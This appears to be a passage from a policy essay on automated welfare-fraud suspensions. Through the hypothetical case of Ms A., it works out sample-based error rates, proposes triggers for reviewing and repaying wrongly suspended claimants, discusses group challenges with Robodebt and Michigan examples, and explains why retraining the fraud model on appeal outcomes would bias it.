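When a reviewer restores Ms A.'s benefit, he should record the cause, "out-of-date register entry", in a form that software can count. The agency can then rerun the fraud software on all 100,000 suspensions without the register's information about partners. Suppose 8,000 scores fall below 0.60, as hers did. All of these suspensions depended on the register entry, though some of the people do have an undeclared partner.

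The agency investigates a random 200 of the 8,000 suspensions and finds that 100 were wrong. Allowing for chance, between 43% and 57% of all the suspensions were right. A threshold of 0.60 makes sense only if at least 60% of suspensions are right, so the agency shouldn't have suspended this group automatically even by its own standard.

It could check all 8,000 in 4,000 hours, at 30 minutes each. If half are wrong and about 300 of the people affected have already won a challenge, it would find about 3,700 more. That is about an hour for each additional person found, compared with seven hours for each valid challenge granted. The number of corrected suspensions would rise from 744 to about 4,450 of the 10,000.

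The agency should decide in advance what triggers such work, because managers under pressure can always argue that the latest case was an exception. The figures below are a starting point.

| Trigger | What the agency must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A successful challenge reveals a cause that could affect others | Count the similar cases | 10 working days |
| Five challenges with the same cause succeed within three months | Check every similar case and repay people without waiting for them to ask | 60 days |
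| A sample shows that fewer than 60% of a group's suspensions are right | Have a caseworker contact people in that group before stopping payment | At once |
| The annual random sample puts the error rate clearly above 5% | Stop all automatic suspensions until a new sample shows improvement | At once |
| A tribunal finds a rule unlawful | Change the rule for everyone, or appeal to a court | 28 days |

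If only 7.4% of wrongly suspended people challenge and win, five successful challenges suggest that about 67 people have the same problem. The 5% limit is a political choice, and whoever makes it should publish the reasons. With 38 mistakes in the sample of 400, the plausible range for the error rate was roughly 6.5% to 12.5%, entirely above the limit, so the agency would have to stop. If it had found 24 mistakes, the range would be about 4% to 8%, which includes the limit, and the agency should enlarge the sample before deciding.

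Stopping all automatic suspensions would also stop the 90% that are right. This is a good reason for the agency to look first for faults affecting particular groups, and to stop all automatic suspensions when it can't find the cause.

The last trigger is based on the Federal Court's remark in the Robodebt class action that the government could have avoided much of the hardship by heeding the tribunal or appealing its decisions. An agency might settle strong cases to avoid an unwelcome ruling, so it should count settlements that change the decision as successful challenges. The Ombudsman recommends that senior executives receive quarterly reports on overturned decisions, settlements and withdrawals. It also suggests a funded test-case programme, like the Australian Taxation Office's, to get disputed points of law decided. At Ms A.'s agency, the separate review unit should send the same reports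 to the ombudsman, and the managers of the fraud programme should not be able to cancel a trigger.

### Challenging as a group

A group challenge can help people who would never file alone. It works best if it includes everyone with the same problem unless they opt out. If people had to opt in, many of the 9,200 who didn't challenge would probably not join either.

The tribunal could decide once whether the agency may stop a benefit because of an unconfirmed register entry. Caseworkers could then use the 30-minute checks to establish whether each person's partner had really moved out. An advice organisation should be able to bring the case, since it can see a pattern across its clients and doesn't depend on the benefit.

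Group litigation is slow without such a procedure. One Michigan class action took more than ten years and ended in a US$20 million settlement in 2024. A settlement can also leave the practice in place. In another case, the state agreed in 2017 to have people review every fraud allegation, but Gilman reports continuing litigation over whether it has done so. Ms A.'s tribunal should require the agency to report the results of a new random sample, so that somebody can check whether the number of mistakes has fallen.

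### The danger of retraining on appeals

The agency may want to retrain its fraud model on the results of challenges. If it used only the 2,600 people who challenged, the model would learn from a group in which 31% of suspensions were wrong, compared with 10% overall. The data would also show no difference between recently separated people and everyone else, because 31% of challenges were valid in both groups.

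Treating every suspension that wasn't overturned as correct would be worse. The agency would label 9,256 innocent people as fraudsters: 9,200 who didn't challenge their suspensions and 56 whose challenges reviewers wrongly refused. Mistakes would seem to affect 0.9% of separated people and 0.7% of others, when the true rates are 20% and 7.5%. These labels would train the new model to predict that people like Ms A. are usually guilty.

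Gartner built models to predict the outcome of health insurance appeals and trained them only on denials that patients had appealed. That data suits the models' purpose, but an insurer couldn't use them to estimate how many of its unappealed denials were wrong.

The agency should use challenges to find the causes of errors, and randomly chosen, freshly investigated cases to measure how common those causes are. It should keep some of those cases out of training to test the new model on them. The agency can fix the fault in Ms A.'s case without retraining, by asking claimants to confirm what the register says about them before the software uses it to stop their payments.
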